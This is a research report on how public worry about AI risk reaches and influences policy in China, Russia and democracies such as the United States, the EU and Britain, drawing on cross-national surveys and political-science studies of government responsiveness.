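# How public opinion on AI risk influences policy in authoritarian and democratic states

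## The question, the terms and the channels of influence

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people think about the technology, including the harms they expect from it. Governments learn about these views in different ways, and only some governments risk losing office if they ignore them. Whether and how public worry about AI changes what governments do may therefore depend on whether a state holds competitive elections.

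The question is puzzling because public opinion on AI does not always match regulation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Seven in ten said that AI needs regulation, with a majority in every country except India, according to KPMG's (2025) full results. In the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, no more than a third thought existing law adequate. Chinese respondents were the least likely to report moderate or greater concern about the risks, yet China's government has had binding rules on AI in force since March 2022.

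Those first Chinese rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that picks videos and goods for users and assigns jobs to delivery workers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists later rules on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, on labels for AI-made content in 2025, and on ethics review and companion chatbots in 2026. Meanwhile, US federal policy moved towards deregulation, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

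The contrast is easy to exaggerate. The European Union has a comprehensive AI Act, while China still has no single AI law. Two-thirds of Chinese respondents reported moderate or high concern, compared with 87 per cent in Greece, where concern was highest. Since 83 per cent of all respondents knew of no AI law or policy in their own country, some were probably asking for rules that already existed.

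### Terms

Public opinion means the views of ordinary people as they appear in surveys, votes, complaints, protest or online discussion. Surveys are the most familiar of these, but Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that results depend heavily on the framing of the question, the sample and the date, and that what people think about AI differs from what they feel and from what they do. Two American polls illustrate the effect of framing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of respondents to an early 2026 survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, and offered "not sure" as an answer. In that survey, 41 per cent chose "not far enough" and more than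 a third were unsure.

A further difficulty in authoritarian states is preference falsification, in which people state a view they do not hold because their true view seems unsafe or unwelcome. This also happens in democracies, but the penalty people fear there is usually social.

AI risk covers any harm that people expect from AI, including job loss, fraud, accidents, weapons and loss of human control. In most countries, people worry most about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, but KPMG found that job loss ranks first or joint first in China. A Chinese rule against deepfakes addresses a different harm, so it is poor evidence that the government responds to public fear of job loss.

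Salience is the weight that people give an issue relative to others, for instance when they vote. Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. The figure does not show how many of them would change their vote over the issue. A voter who wants AI rules but cares more about rent may well re-elect a politician who opposes the rules.

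A state is democratic if its government can lose power in competitive elections, and authoritarian if in practice it cannot, whether or not it holds elections. The difference is one of degree, since a government may let opposition parties stand but deny them airtime, money or their best-known candidates. China and Russia are both authoritarian by this definition, but their leaders learn about public opinion in different ways. The Chinese Communist Party permits no national contest between parties, and its leaders learn of discontent largely from complaints, online monitoring and the reports of lower officials. Russia's leaders hold multi-party elections that they do not expect to lose, and can study the results along with commissioned polls.

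### How opinion reaches a government

A channel of influence is a route by which public opinion reaches policymakers. It works only if someone with power learns what the public thinks and would be worse off for ignoring it.

In elections, public opinion on AI influences policy through parties. Voters form a view of AI, and some care enough to let it affect their vote. Candidates and party pollsters notice this, and one party promises a rule that its rival does not. If that party wins, its legislators have a reason to keep the promise because they must seek re-election. Politicians who ignore public opinion may lose their seats, but only if every one of these steps happens. Where the parties look alike on AI, voters cannot use their votes to favour one party's position over the other's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential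 election, would have done better or worse than President Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 per cent.

In a referendum on AI, people vote on a single question, so taxes and immigration don't draw their attention away from it. The consequences for a government that defies the result depend on whether the vote is legally binding. Authoritarian governments also hold such votes, as Russia did on constitutional amendments in 2020. Officials who fail to deliver turnout may face consequences, but voters cannot remove the government.

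Protest first reaches a different audience: the police, local officials and the company that provoked it. National leaders hear of it if it grows or if footage spreads. A mayor in a democracy who ignores a protest against a new data centre faces delay, bad coverage and perhaps electoral defeat. In China the authorities tightly restrict strikes and demonstrations, but people still hold them. Officials there worry that a local dispute will turn into collective action, in which people act together instead of complaining individually. Researchers have tested the effects of this worry experimentally on county governments. It gives officials a reason to make concessions and a reason to suppress the protest, and they can do both at once. Because protesting is so much riskier in China or Russia, the absence of protest there is weak evidence that people are content.

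Public comment follows a more orderly procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites written reactions until a deadline, and then issues a final text. The comments are addressed to the officials who drafted the rule, and companies and their lawyers are often better placed to write them than ordinary people are. An American federal agency that leaves significant objections unanswered risks having a court void the rule. Chinese ministries also publish drafts for comment, but Chinese courts have no comparable power over a ministry's regulations, so a ministry that ignores the public mostly risks a worse rule and more complaints later.

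Even when a draft changes after comment, it can be hard to tell why. Between the draft and the final version of China's algorithm rules, the drafters added protections for elderly users, a ban on algorithmic fake news and an article against monopolistic conduct. They also removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Graham Webster, who set out these changes in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), thought the monopoly article probably reflected the role of the market regulator, which had joined the agencies in charge. If so, at least that change came from inside the state.

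People can petition or complain without waiting for the government to publish a draft law or rule. In Britain, a parliamentary petition with 10,000 signatures gets a written reply from the government. China has long run offices for "letters and visits" from aggrieved citizens. China's algorithm rules also require companies to give users an easy way to complain, and they allow any person or organisation to report a violation to the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a public platform for complaints about AI in June 2026, according to Legal 500. Such a platform gives officials a steady supply of information about companies that break the rules, but it is poorly suited to objections to the rules themselves. Officials can also deal with each complaint separately, before the people who complained find one another.

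Cases in courts and labour arbitration begin with one person's grievance. A company in Hangzhou replaced a tech worker named Zhou with AI and dismissed him after he refused a pay cut. Chinese law sends labour disputes to arbitration before trial, as Global Neighbours explains in its account of the case. The arbitration panel backed Zhou, and the company sued in the Yuhang District Court, which found that AI doing the work more cheaply was not a lawful ground for dismissal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the finding, as Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports, while the central leadership was urging industry to adopt AI widely. Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees* dates the ruling to 28 April 2026 and places it in a set of "typical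 cases", decisions that Chinese courts publicise as examples.

A ruling of this kind binds one employer and serves as a warning to others. Judges need not consider how many people share the grievance, so litigation is an indirect channel for public opinion in any country. Independent courts can also rule against the government, which must then comply or change the law. Judges in China and Russia seldom have that freedom in politically important cases.

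News media are the last channel, and influence runs through them in both directions. In a democracy, reporters publicise a harm, editors judge that the audience cares, and politicians treat the coverage as a rough forecast of what voters will raise with them. Ignoring it damages their reputation first and may later lose them votes. Chinese state media also expose harms, especially those caused by companies or local offices, but the party-state decides how far a story may go. It calls this steering of discussion through state media and censorship "opinion guidance".

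China's algorithm rules are partly a tool for such guidance. Platforms must display content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches, and they may not manipulate those lists to sway opinion for their own ends. A service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people must register with the regulator within ten working days of starting. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reasonably counted China's rules among the first major moves by an AI power to govern the technology. But a government can regulate early for several reasons, including to control what people read rather than to address their fears.

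All of these channels except competitive elections exist in some form in both kinds of state, but they are weaker where such elections are absent. An American official who ignores a protest or hostile press coverage has to consider the voters who agree with it, while a Chinese or Russian official has to consider superiors, who may punish subordinates either for letting trouble grow or for giving in to it.

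### Agreement and influence

A government's policy can match public opinion without having been influenced by it. Congruence is agreement between policy and majority opinion, whatever the reason for it. Responsiveness is a change in policy caused by a change in public opinion.

Suppose a country has ten policies on AI and seven match what most people want, so congruence is 70 per cent. Suppose also that over five years opinion moved on only four of the ten. On two of those four, the government later changed its policy, and both now match. On the third, state television promoted a rule already in force and the public came to support it. On the fourth, the government did nothing. Opinion did not move on the other six, four of which happen to match.

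The seven matches therefore consist of two possible responses, one case of successful persuasion and four agreements of unknown origin. The government responded in at most two of the four cases where a response could have been observed, and perhaps in fewer, because it may have had other reasons for the two changes. Responsiveness also does not guarantee congruence. If a government raises a fine from one million to four million after a public outcry, but most people want ten million, it has responded and still disagrees with the majority.

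Much of the evidence offered in this field concerns congruence between public opinion and policy. In KPMG's survey, a large majority of Chinese respondents said current safeguards on AI were adequate, and 49 per cent knew of some AI law or policy, the highest share of any country surveyed. The rules may have earned that confidence, but general trust in the government, opinion guidance or caution in answering a survey could produce the same figures.

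### Four questions for each case

Showing that public opinion influenced a policy, rather than merely agreed with it, requires asking the same questions of every case. The first is whether the opinion came before the policy. Answering it takes evidence, such as a survey, a wave of complaints or a strike, dated before officials settled on the policy. Such evidence is scarcer than the number of polls suggests. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. Unless surveys repeat the same questions in the same words, nobody can tell when opinion changed.

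Showing that public opinion influenced a policy requires evidence that policymakers knew of that opinion and acted on it. A minister's citation of a survey or an agency's published summary of comments can show that they knew. An altered draft, a stated reason or a record of deliberation can show that they acted. Other pressures could also explain the outcome. Companies lobby, ministries compete for jurisdiction, security services have their own demands, and governments watch foreign rivals. A single scandal can also alarm the public and officials in the same week, so that policy appears to follow opinion when both followed the event.

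The Hangzhou ruling does poorly on this test, although it pleased people who fear for their jobs. Fear of job loss was already prominent in China more than a year before the ruling, and the judges almost certainly knew about it. But the reported reasons for the decision all come from existing labour law, which is enough to explain the result. The court's choice to publicise the case is more plausibly a response to public opinion, but establishing that would require some record of the court's reasons.

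Governments may also influence public opinion. Opinion guidance is the most obvious example, but elected leaders also campaign for their policies, and voters often adopt the position of the party they already support. If the only surveys were taken after a policy was announced, the policy itself may have produced the agreement they show.

This report draws on eight cases. Three are from China, covering delivery riders, robotaxis and jobs, and chatbot rules. One is Russia's AI law of 2026. Two are from the United States, covering data centres and federal law. One covers the European Union and Britain together, and one covers autonomous weapons and the most advanced AI systems. The cases were chosen to vary in political system, channel and outcome, and they include failures because a list of successes would make any government look attentive to public opinion. They are not a random sample,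 so they can't be used to calculate how often China or the United States follows public opinion on AI. Cases that left a public record are also more likely to appear than cases that officials settled quietly. The evidence on Russia is the thinnest. Neither the 47-country survey nor the 30-country survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in 2025 covered it.

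## What earlier research found about when governments follow the public

Political scientists studied whether governments follow public opinion long before AI became a political issue. In democracies, they mostly compare polls with budgets, laws and legislators' votes. That is harder in authoritarian states, where policymaking is secret and polls are less reliable, so researchers there have sent test complaints to officials, surveyed the officials themselves and recorded which online posts censors delete. The two kinds of research measure somewhat different things, since a county office can answer a citizen's letter without changing any policy.

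### The thermostat model

The best-known account of how opinion and policy affect each other in democracies is the thermostat model of Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka. The public is like a thermostat, which signals "more" when the room is too cold and "less" when it is too warm, and the government is like the furnace. The model starts from a simple difference:

R = D − P

P is the actual level of policy, usually spending. D is the level the public wants. R is the public's relative preference, which is positive when people want more than they are getting and negative when they want less. Pollsters cannot easily measure D, because few people have a figure in mind for, say, the defence budget, but they can measure R by asking whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. If D stays the same, R should fall whenever spending rises. Researchers test this by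 checking whether R and spending are negatively related over many years.

A second equation describes the government:

Change in P = (g × R) + (h × G)

Here R is the previous year's relative preference and G is the party in power. g measures how far a government adjusts policy to opinion whichever party is in office, and h measures how much difference the party makes. Even if g is zero, opinion can affect policy by changing who wins the election.

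Suppose a government spends 100 billion on health, the public on average wants 120 billion (D), g is 0.5 and the party in power makes no difference. R is 20, so the next budget rises by 10, to 110. R then falls to 10, and fewer people tell pollsters that they want more spending, although nobody's ideal has changed. If a hospital scandal then raises D to 140, R jumps to 30 and the budget rises by 15, to 125. When the scandal fades and D returns to 120, R is −5 and the public wants cuts. Someone who saw only the last poll might think that voters had turned against public health care, even though they want the same level of spending as at the start.

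Grossmann's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* describes this pattern as well established across democracies. Americans, for example, want less military, health or welfare spending after it rises, and more after it falls. This finding is about how the public reacts to the government. Only g measures how the government reacts to the public, and a government could pay little attention to public opinion even if the public follows policy closely.

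Soroka (2017) argued that the public reacts as the model describes only if it has enough clear and accurate information about policy change, and that federalism, the division of power between national and regional governments, especially affects how clear that information is. If a state government and a national government both fund a service, a voter who sees it improve may not know which to credit.

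### How often policy matches the majority

The thermostat model is about responsiveness, whereas Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips measured congruence in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). They estimated opinion in every American state on 39 policies, including abortion, gambling and health care, and compared it with the law. State policy matched the majority only about half the time, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no policy.

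Yet Lax and Phillips also found that states were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it. The two findings are compatible. If states adopted a rule only once support reached about 65 per cent, opinion would affect adoption, but every state with support between 50 and 65 per cent would still go against its majority.

Policies that attracted more public attention were more likely to follow opinion and to match the majority. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven prominent health and immigration policies, confirmed the overall democratic deficit with newer data but found some improvement on those seven. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

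Polls may not show how people would vote on a real decision. Matsusaka (2024) avoided this problem by comparing legislators' votes on laws with their districts' results in referendums on the same laws. The referendums took place in nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a law the legislature has passed. Across 32 laws and 4,094 individual votes, legislators sided with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time. This figure may not hold for ordinary legislation, because opponents had organised a petition against each of these laws. In the published version of the study, Matsusaka (2025) noted that direct comparisons of specific policies with majority opinion find a match only about half the time.

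### Whose opinion counts

A majority may also get its way only because richer people want the same thing. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined this possibility in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people (the 50th percentile) and affluent people (the 90th percentile), recorded which organised interest groups were for and against it, and checked whether the change happened within four years of the survey.

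Gilens and Page first compared each group's preferences with policy outcomes separately, then put all three groups' preferences into one statistical model. The model estimates how much each group's preferences matter when those of the other two stay the same. A larger estimate means a stronger link with policy.

| Preferences of | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
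| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans have little or no independent influence on policy, and that they get what they want mainly when the affluent want it too. Many newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their finding.

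Bashir (2015) objected that the data could not support so sharp a contrast, because affluent and middle-income people agree about most policies. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the raw data, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, few cases show which group influenced policy, and a statistical model may attribute almost all the influence to one of them by chance.

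Bashir tested this with simulated data. He created artificial preferences with the same correlations, set the true influence of average citizens himself, and ran the regression to see whether it would recover that number. When the true figure was about 0.4, more than half the figure for the affluent, the regression estimate was practically zero in over a fifth of the trials. Gilens and Page responded in the same journal, concentrating on this simulation, which they described as the most novel part of Bashir's paper.

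Bashir also makes points that don't depend on simulation. The full model explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes, so it leaves out most of what decides American policy. Changes favoured by at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans happened 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for changes favoured by at least 80 per cent of the affluent. Both groups often failed to get changes they wanted, and when they disagreed, each got its way about equally often.

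In earlier work, Gilens looked only at policies that divided rich and poor, where one side has to lose. More recently, Enns (2026) criticized this restriction in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showing that it produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of several groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

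An invented example with two equally large sets of proposals shows how this can happen. The rich prefer the first set, and governments adopt 40 per cent of these proposals when middle-income support is 30 per cent, and 60 per cent when it is 50 per cent. People on middle incomes prefer the second set, but these proposals cost more, so governments adopt only 20 per cent of them at 50 per cent support and 40 per cent at 70 per cent support. Within each set, governments adopt more proposals when middle-income support is higher. But when the sets are combined, the adoption rate is 40 per cent at every level of support, so middle-income opinion appears irrelevant. The constant rate could mean that the rich decide, or only that expensive proposals are hard to pass.

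Given these criticisms, it is reasonable to think that affluent Americans have somewhat more influence than average ones, but not that average Americans have none. The figure for organised groups is less in doubt, since Bashir's simulation tested the comparison between the two income groups. That figure matters for any policy that an industry is organised to oppose.

### How repression hides public opinion

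An elected government that misreads the public eventually learns of its mistake in an election. An authoritarian ruler lacks that correction and often shuts off other ways of learning what people think. People who fear punishment stop complaining, so the ruler can no longer tell whether they are content or frightened. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city object to a new surveillance system. If complaining is safe, 400 of them write to the mayor. After the police visit a few of the letter writers, only 20 people write. Those 20 letters could come from 50 objectors who feel safe complaining or 1,000 who are afraid, so the mayor might wrongly conclude that the objections have faded. If the number of objectors then doubles, the mayor gets only 40 letters and may not recognize the scale of the opposition until people protest in the street.

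Subordinates make the problem worse, because local officials whose promotion depends on calm have good reason to leave complaints out of their reports to superiors. National leaders therefore gain from channels that bypass local officials, as long as people do not use them to organise against the leaders.

### What officials in China respond to

China's censors seem to have made roughly this trade-off when Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied them in 2011. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites as soon as they appeared, and later checked which had been deleted. Posts that sharply criticised the government and its leaders were no more likely to be deleted than other posts. The censors concentrated on bursts of discussion about events that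 could lead to collective action, and deleted both posts that attacked the government and posts that supported it.

King, Pan and Roberts later opened accounts on about a hundred sites, posted their own texts and found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that an unnoticed difference between the posts explained the deletions. Most of this evidence comes from before or just after Xi Jinping became leader in late 2012, and controls on speech have tightened since. It is therefore better evidence of what censors fear most than of how much criticism they allow now.

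Fear of collective action also influences how local officials treat individual citizens. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests to the websites of 2,103 county governments, each from a fictitious citizen in financial difficulty who asked about obtaining social assistance. They randomly assigned each county to one of four versions. The first contained only the request. The second added that the writer might join with others in the same position to take action. The third threatened to report the county to higher authorities if it did not help, and the fourth presented the writer as a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

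About a third of counties answered the plain request. Each of the two threats raised the response rate by roughly ten percentage points or slightly less. Party loyalty made no clear difference. Wu replicated the core analyses and reports the same pattern. Because the messages were randomly assigned to counties, the threats must have caused the higher response rates. Few other studies of authoritarian governments can establish causation.

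The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly, which China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* explains as replying where every visitor to the site could read the answer. Unlike a private reply, a public one can also calm other people who have the same problem. Still, the experiment measured replies about an existing benefit, and counties could reply without changing any rules.

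Online services for contacting city leaders in China answer ordinary requests about as often as comparable services in democracies. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals to these services, known as "mayor's mailboxes". The mailboxes worked better in richer cities and in places with more social conflict. Distelhorst and Hou argue that the government replies because it gains information from the letters, and people will stop writing if nobody answers.

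In a survey experiment, Meng, Pan and Yang (2017, *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*) asked 1,377 provincial and city leaders whether they would let such messages affect policy. The leaders were generally willing to incorporate citizens' suggestions from both formal channels and the internet. When they saw relations between citizens and the state as hostile, they were less willing to use suggestions from the internet, but just as willing to use those from formal channels. Officials may describe themselves as more open than they are, so the difference between the two channels is more informative than their overall stated willingness.

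Other researchers have looked for changes in policy itself. In *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019) analysed more than 900,000 petitions on a major Chinese platform. A substantial share concerned poorer people's problems and came from less developed rural and suburban areas. Where there were more petitions, local governments gave more weight to social welfare and extended a benefit for people on low incomes. This is closer to opinion changing policy than a reply on a website is, although the researchers could not assign petitions at random.

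Publicity can make local officials enforce rules that already exist. *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability* reports a nationwide experiment that randomly varied how citizens' appeals about polluting companies were sent. When an appeal went to the regulator publicly on social media, the company's later violations fell by 60 per cent, its air pollution by 12.4 per cent and its water pollution by 3.8 per cent. Appeals sent privately had only a marginal effect. The citizens were asking officials to apply national standards, so the public and the central government were on the same side.

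Rory Truex described the limits of this kind of influence in *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), a study of China's national legislature, the National People's Congress. Its deputies do not face competitive elections, but Truex found that their proposals reflected the concerns of the people they represented on everyday matters such as health and the local economy. They did not take up demands for political reform, a pattern he called "representation within bounds". Within those bounds, specialists can also influence policy through advisory bodies, where selected citizens submit ideas to the government. *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* found that officials' suggestions to these bodies were no more likely to be implemented than those of entrepreneurs and professionals. Such influence may improve policy, but it reflects expert opinion, which is weak evidence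 of what the wider public thinks.

### Why the Kremlin pays for polls

Most of this research is specific to China. Russia's leaders rely more on surveys and on the president's personal popularity.

In *Informational Autocrats* (2019) and *Spin Dictators* (2022), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman explain why popularity matters to such rulers. Most citizens cannot directly observe whether their ruler is competent, so they judge from their living standards and the news. A minority is better informed, so the ruler buys its silence or censors it, and he fills television with good news. He uses mass violence sparingly because it would suggest to the majority that something was wrong. As long as most people think he governs well, he can win elections with only moderate cheating, and rivals inside the elite have less reason to challenge him.

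Such a ruler has strong reasons to find out what people think. If a policy is unpopular, he can change it or change what people hear about it. Guriev and Treisman's account implies that he will prefer the second whenever it is easier, which it usually is if the problem is distant or technical. People who buy food every week are much harder to persuade that prices have not risen.

The Kremlin commissions surveys from VTsIOM, a state-owned company, and from the Public Opinion Foundation. It also receives unpublished polls from the Federal Protective Service, which guards the president. The authorities have sometimes made concessions after such polls. In 2019, residents of Yekaterinburg protested against building a cathedral in a city park, and President Vladimir Putin suggested asking the public. VTsIOM found that 74 per cent of residents thought the park was a bad location, and the authorities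 gave up the site.

A larger case came in 2018, when the government announced that it would raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. Surveys by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, found that about nine in ten Russians were opposed, and Putin's approval rating fell from around 80 per cent to below 70. In August he reduced the new age for women to 60. The opposition came before the concession, and the Kremlin knew about it. But protests and approaching regional elections added to the pressure, so polling alone may not have persuaded him. He also kept the main change the public opposed, a higher retirement age.

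Polls also serve as publicity. In 2019 VTsIOM asked people to name politicians they trusted, and only about 32 per cent named Putin. After the Kremlin's spokesman asked for an explanation, the company also asked directly whether people trusted Putin, and 72 per cent said yes. Both results may have been accurate, because the questions were different, but a pollster that has to please its client is a less reliable source of bad news.

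The Kremlin's information about public opinion has probably worsened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. New laws made it a crime to criticize the war, and Guriev and Treisman have described Russia as moving back towards rule by fear. People who worry about answering questions on the war honestly may become cautious on other subjects too, which is why researchers use list experiments, a survey method that hides individual answers.

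### What the research predicts for AI

None of these studies examined AI policy. They covered issues such as budgets, welfare, pollution and pensions, which people know from experience and on which governments have long records. The predictions that follow extend their results to AI, a newer subject that may prove different, particularly because governments also treat it as a contest with foreign rivals.

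According to the thermostat model, demand for AI regulation in democracies will ease after a government visibly regulates and grow after it deregulates. This effect should be weak for AI because most people don't know of any AI law in their own country, so they have nothing to react to. American voters will find it especially hard to tell whether regulation has increased, because state and federal policy are moving in opposite directions. Continued demand for more rules from a large majority of Americans therefore wouldn't show that politicians have done nothing.

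Elected politicians will probably respond most to the worries that are salient to voters. A data centre that raises local electricity bills gives voters a visible harm and an official to blame. Loss of human control over advanced AI may worry more people in a survey, but few have experienced anything like it, and it is unlikely to decide many votes until an accident or a political campaign makes it seem imminent. Governments will probably also adopt rules more slowly where AI companies jointly oppose them. They are more likely to act on concerns that rich and poor share, such as fraud or harm to children, especially if companies are divided or some of them want a common national rule.

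In China, a public worry about AI is likely to have the most effect when the people who share it could act together. Delivery riders and taxi drivers, for example, work in the same streets, have the same grievance and can stop work on the same day. Officials are likely to respond with concessions, often at a company's expense, while censors delete calls to gather. Complaints about fraud or harmful chatbots could also lead to action without any threat of protest, because national leaders can learn from them which companies and local regulators are failing. Fears about the state's own use of AI, such as in censorship or police surveillance, are likely to have little effect. The public has little to complain about yet over loss of control of AI, and nobody in particular to protest against. If Beijing acts on that risk, it will more likely be because of advice from scientists than public pressure.

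In Russia, public opinion on AI will probably influence policy only if AI begins to damage the president's standing, and the influence will probably be stronger shortly before an election. Widespread fraud using cloned voices might do that damage, since victims lose their own money and television cannot persuade them that they haven't. Most other worries about AI are still remote enough from people's lives for the Kremlin to manage them through the news.

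These predictions could be wrong. The research on China would not easily explain a strict rule adopted in response to scattered public fear that had produced few complaints, no prospect of protest and no pressure from experts or ministries. The American research would not easily explain a federal law that passed despite united opposition from the AI industry and addressed a risk few voters considered important.

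## What people in China, Russia and the democracies say about AI risk

People in China are much more positive about AI than people in most rich democracies, and Russians seem to fall in between. Pollsters have found this gap with many different questions, but the reasons for it are harder to establish. People may give an optimistic answer because they have found AI useful, because their government promotes it, because disagreeing seems unwise, or because they fear being left behind.

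### Optimism across countries

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Zilan Qian notes in the magazine Asterisk that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. Ipsos supplied the Chinese figures to Stanford HAI and may not have published them itself, so they are harder to check than the rest.

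In November 2025 the public relations company Edelman published a poll of about 5,000 people in five countries that showed a similar gap. In China 87 per cent said they trusted AI, compared with 67 per cent in Brazil, 39 per cent in Germany, 36 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the United States. In its 47-country survey, KPMG asked employees more specifically whether they were willing to rely on AI's output and give it information at work. The gap was smaller, with 73 per cent of Chinese and 52 per cent of American respondents willing to do so.

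A country's political system doesn't explain this pattern well. In the Ipsos data, China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and Indonesia holds competitive elections. The most pessimistic countries are mostly English-speaking. A year later, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reported that, of the 32 countries in its 2026 survey, the United States had the largest share of people expecting AI to make the national economy worse. Canada, Australia and Britain were also more nervous and less excited than most.

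People can be both optimistic and worried about AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 52 per cent of people worldwide said AI products made them nervous, so some must have been nervous about products they thought beneficial on balance. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covered 25 countries but not China or Russia, respondents could say they were equally concerned and excited. Of the rest, more were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

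Pew has repeatedly asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. In the latest round, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people from 22 to 28 June. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share who were more concerned than excited at 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Nearly all the increase therefore came in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An American policy adopted in 2025 or 2026 could be a delayed response to that increase, but concern on this measure has not surged since.

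### Russians and Americans on the same questions

The Russian state pollster VTsIOM copied questions that Pew had asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025, so the two countries' answers can be compared directly. VTsIOM surveyed 1,600 Russian adults online in May 2026, according to Kommersant's *Most Russians Worry about Losing Skills because of AI*. The main results come from that article, VTsIOM's own release and a fuller report, Mail.ru's *VTsIOM Finds Differences in Russian and American Attitudes to AI*.

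| Answer | Russia, 2026 (%) | United States, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 25 | 50 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 47 | 38 |
| More excited than concerned | 21 | 10 |
| AI's benefits for society are high or very high | 41 | 25 |
| AI's risks for society are high or very high | 52 | 57 |
| Worried that people will lose the ability to do things themselves | 78 | 82 |
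| AI should play no role in governing the country | 59 | 60 |
| AI should play a big role in detecting benefit fraud | 58 | 32 |

More Russians were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, and the largest group was both concerned and excited, so the title of VTsIOM's release, *AI that Alarms (Americans) and Inspires (Russians)*, is misleading. Russians rated the risks almost as highly as Americans did and differed mostly in expecting greater benefits. Their worry may also be milder, since 15 per cent called the risks "very high", compared with about a quarter of Americans.

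The two surveys took place almost a year apart, but that doesn't explain the gap, because American concern was slightly higher in 2026 than in 2025. VTsIOM surveyed only internet users, which might have made Russians look keener on AI than they are.

Ksenia Demina, who ran the Russian study, told Mail.ru that AI still had only a weak effect on Russians' lives and work. Fear of losing a job to automation came last in VTsIOM's ranking of digital fears. She said Americans and Chinese were already facing dismissals that employers justified by citing AI, and that Russians should expect something similar in time. Her explanation may account for the difference between Russia and the United States, but if it is right, we would also expect widespread alarm in China.

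Russians' acceptance of AI also depends on what it is used for. They accept it for forecasting the weather or catching financial crime, but about three-quarters reject it for religious advice. In another survey, VTsIOM's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a third of respondents doubted that AI could ever make decisions on moral grounds. Most respondents wanted it to suggest options and leave the decision to a person.

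### Wanting AI and wanting it regulated

People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. About 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and about 85 per cent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it, so at least about 65 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

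Only 35 per cent of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed it. American polls on similar questions, mostly from a year earlier, found 51 to 61 per cent support. The students chose surveillance more often than any other AI risk when asked which concerned them most.

This sample is weak evidence of what the Chinese public as a whole thinks. The researchers recruited participants through online forums open only to students of the two universities and paid them a small sum. About 60 per cent were men, who were more optimistic than the women. The results are more useful as a guide to the views of people who may later run ministries and technology companies.

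In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested what kind of regulation people want. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They first asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation, and the average was above the midpoint in every country.

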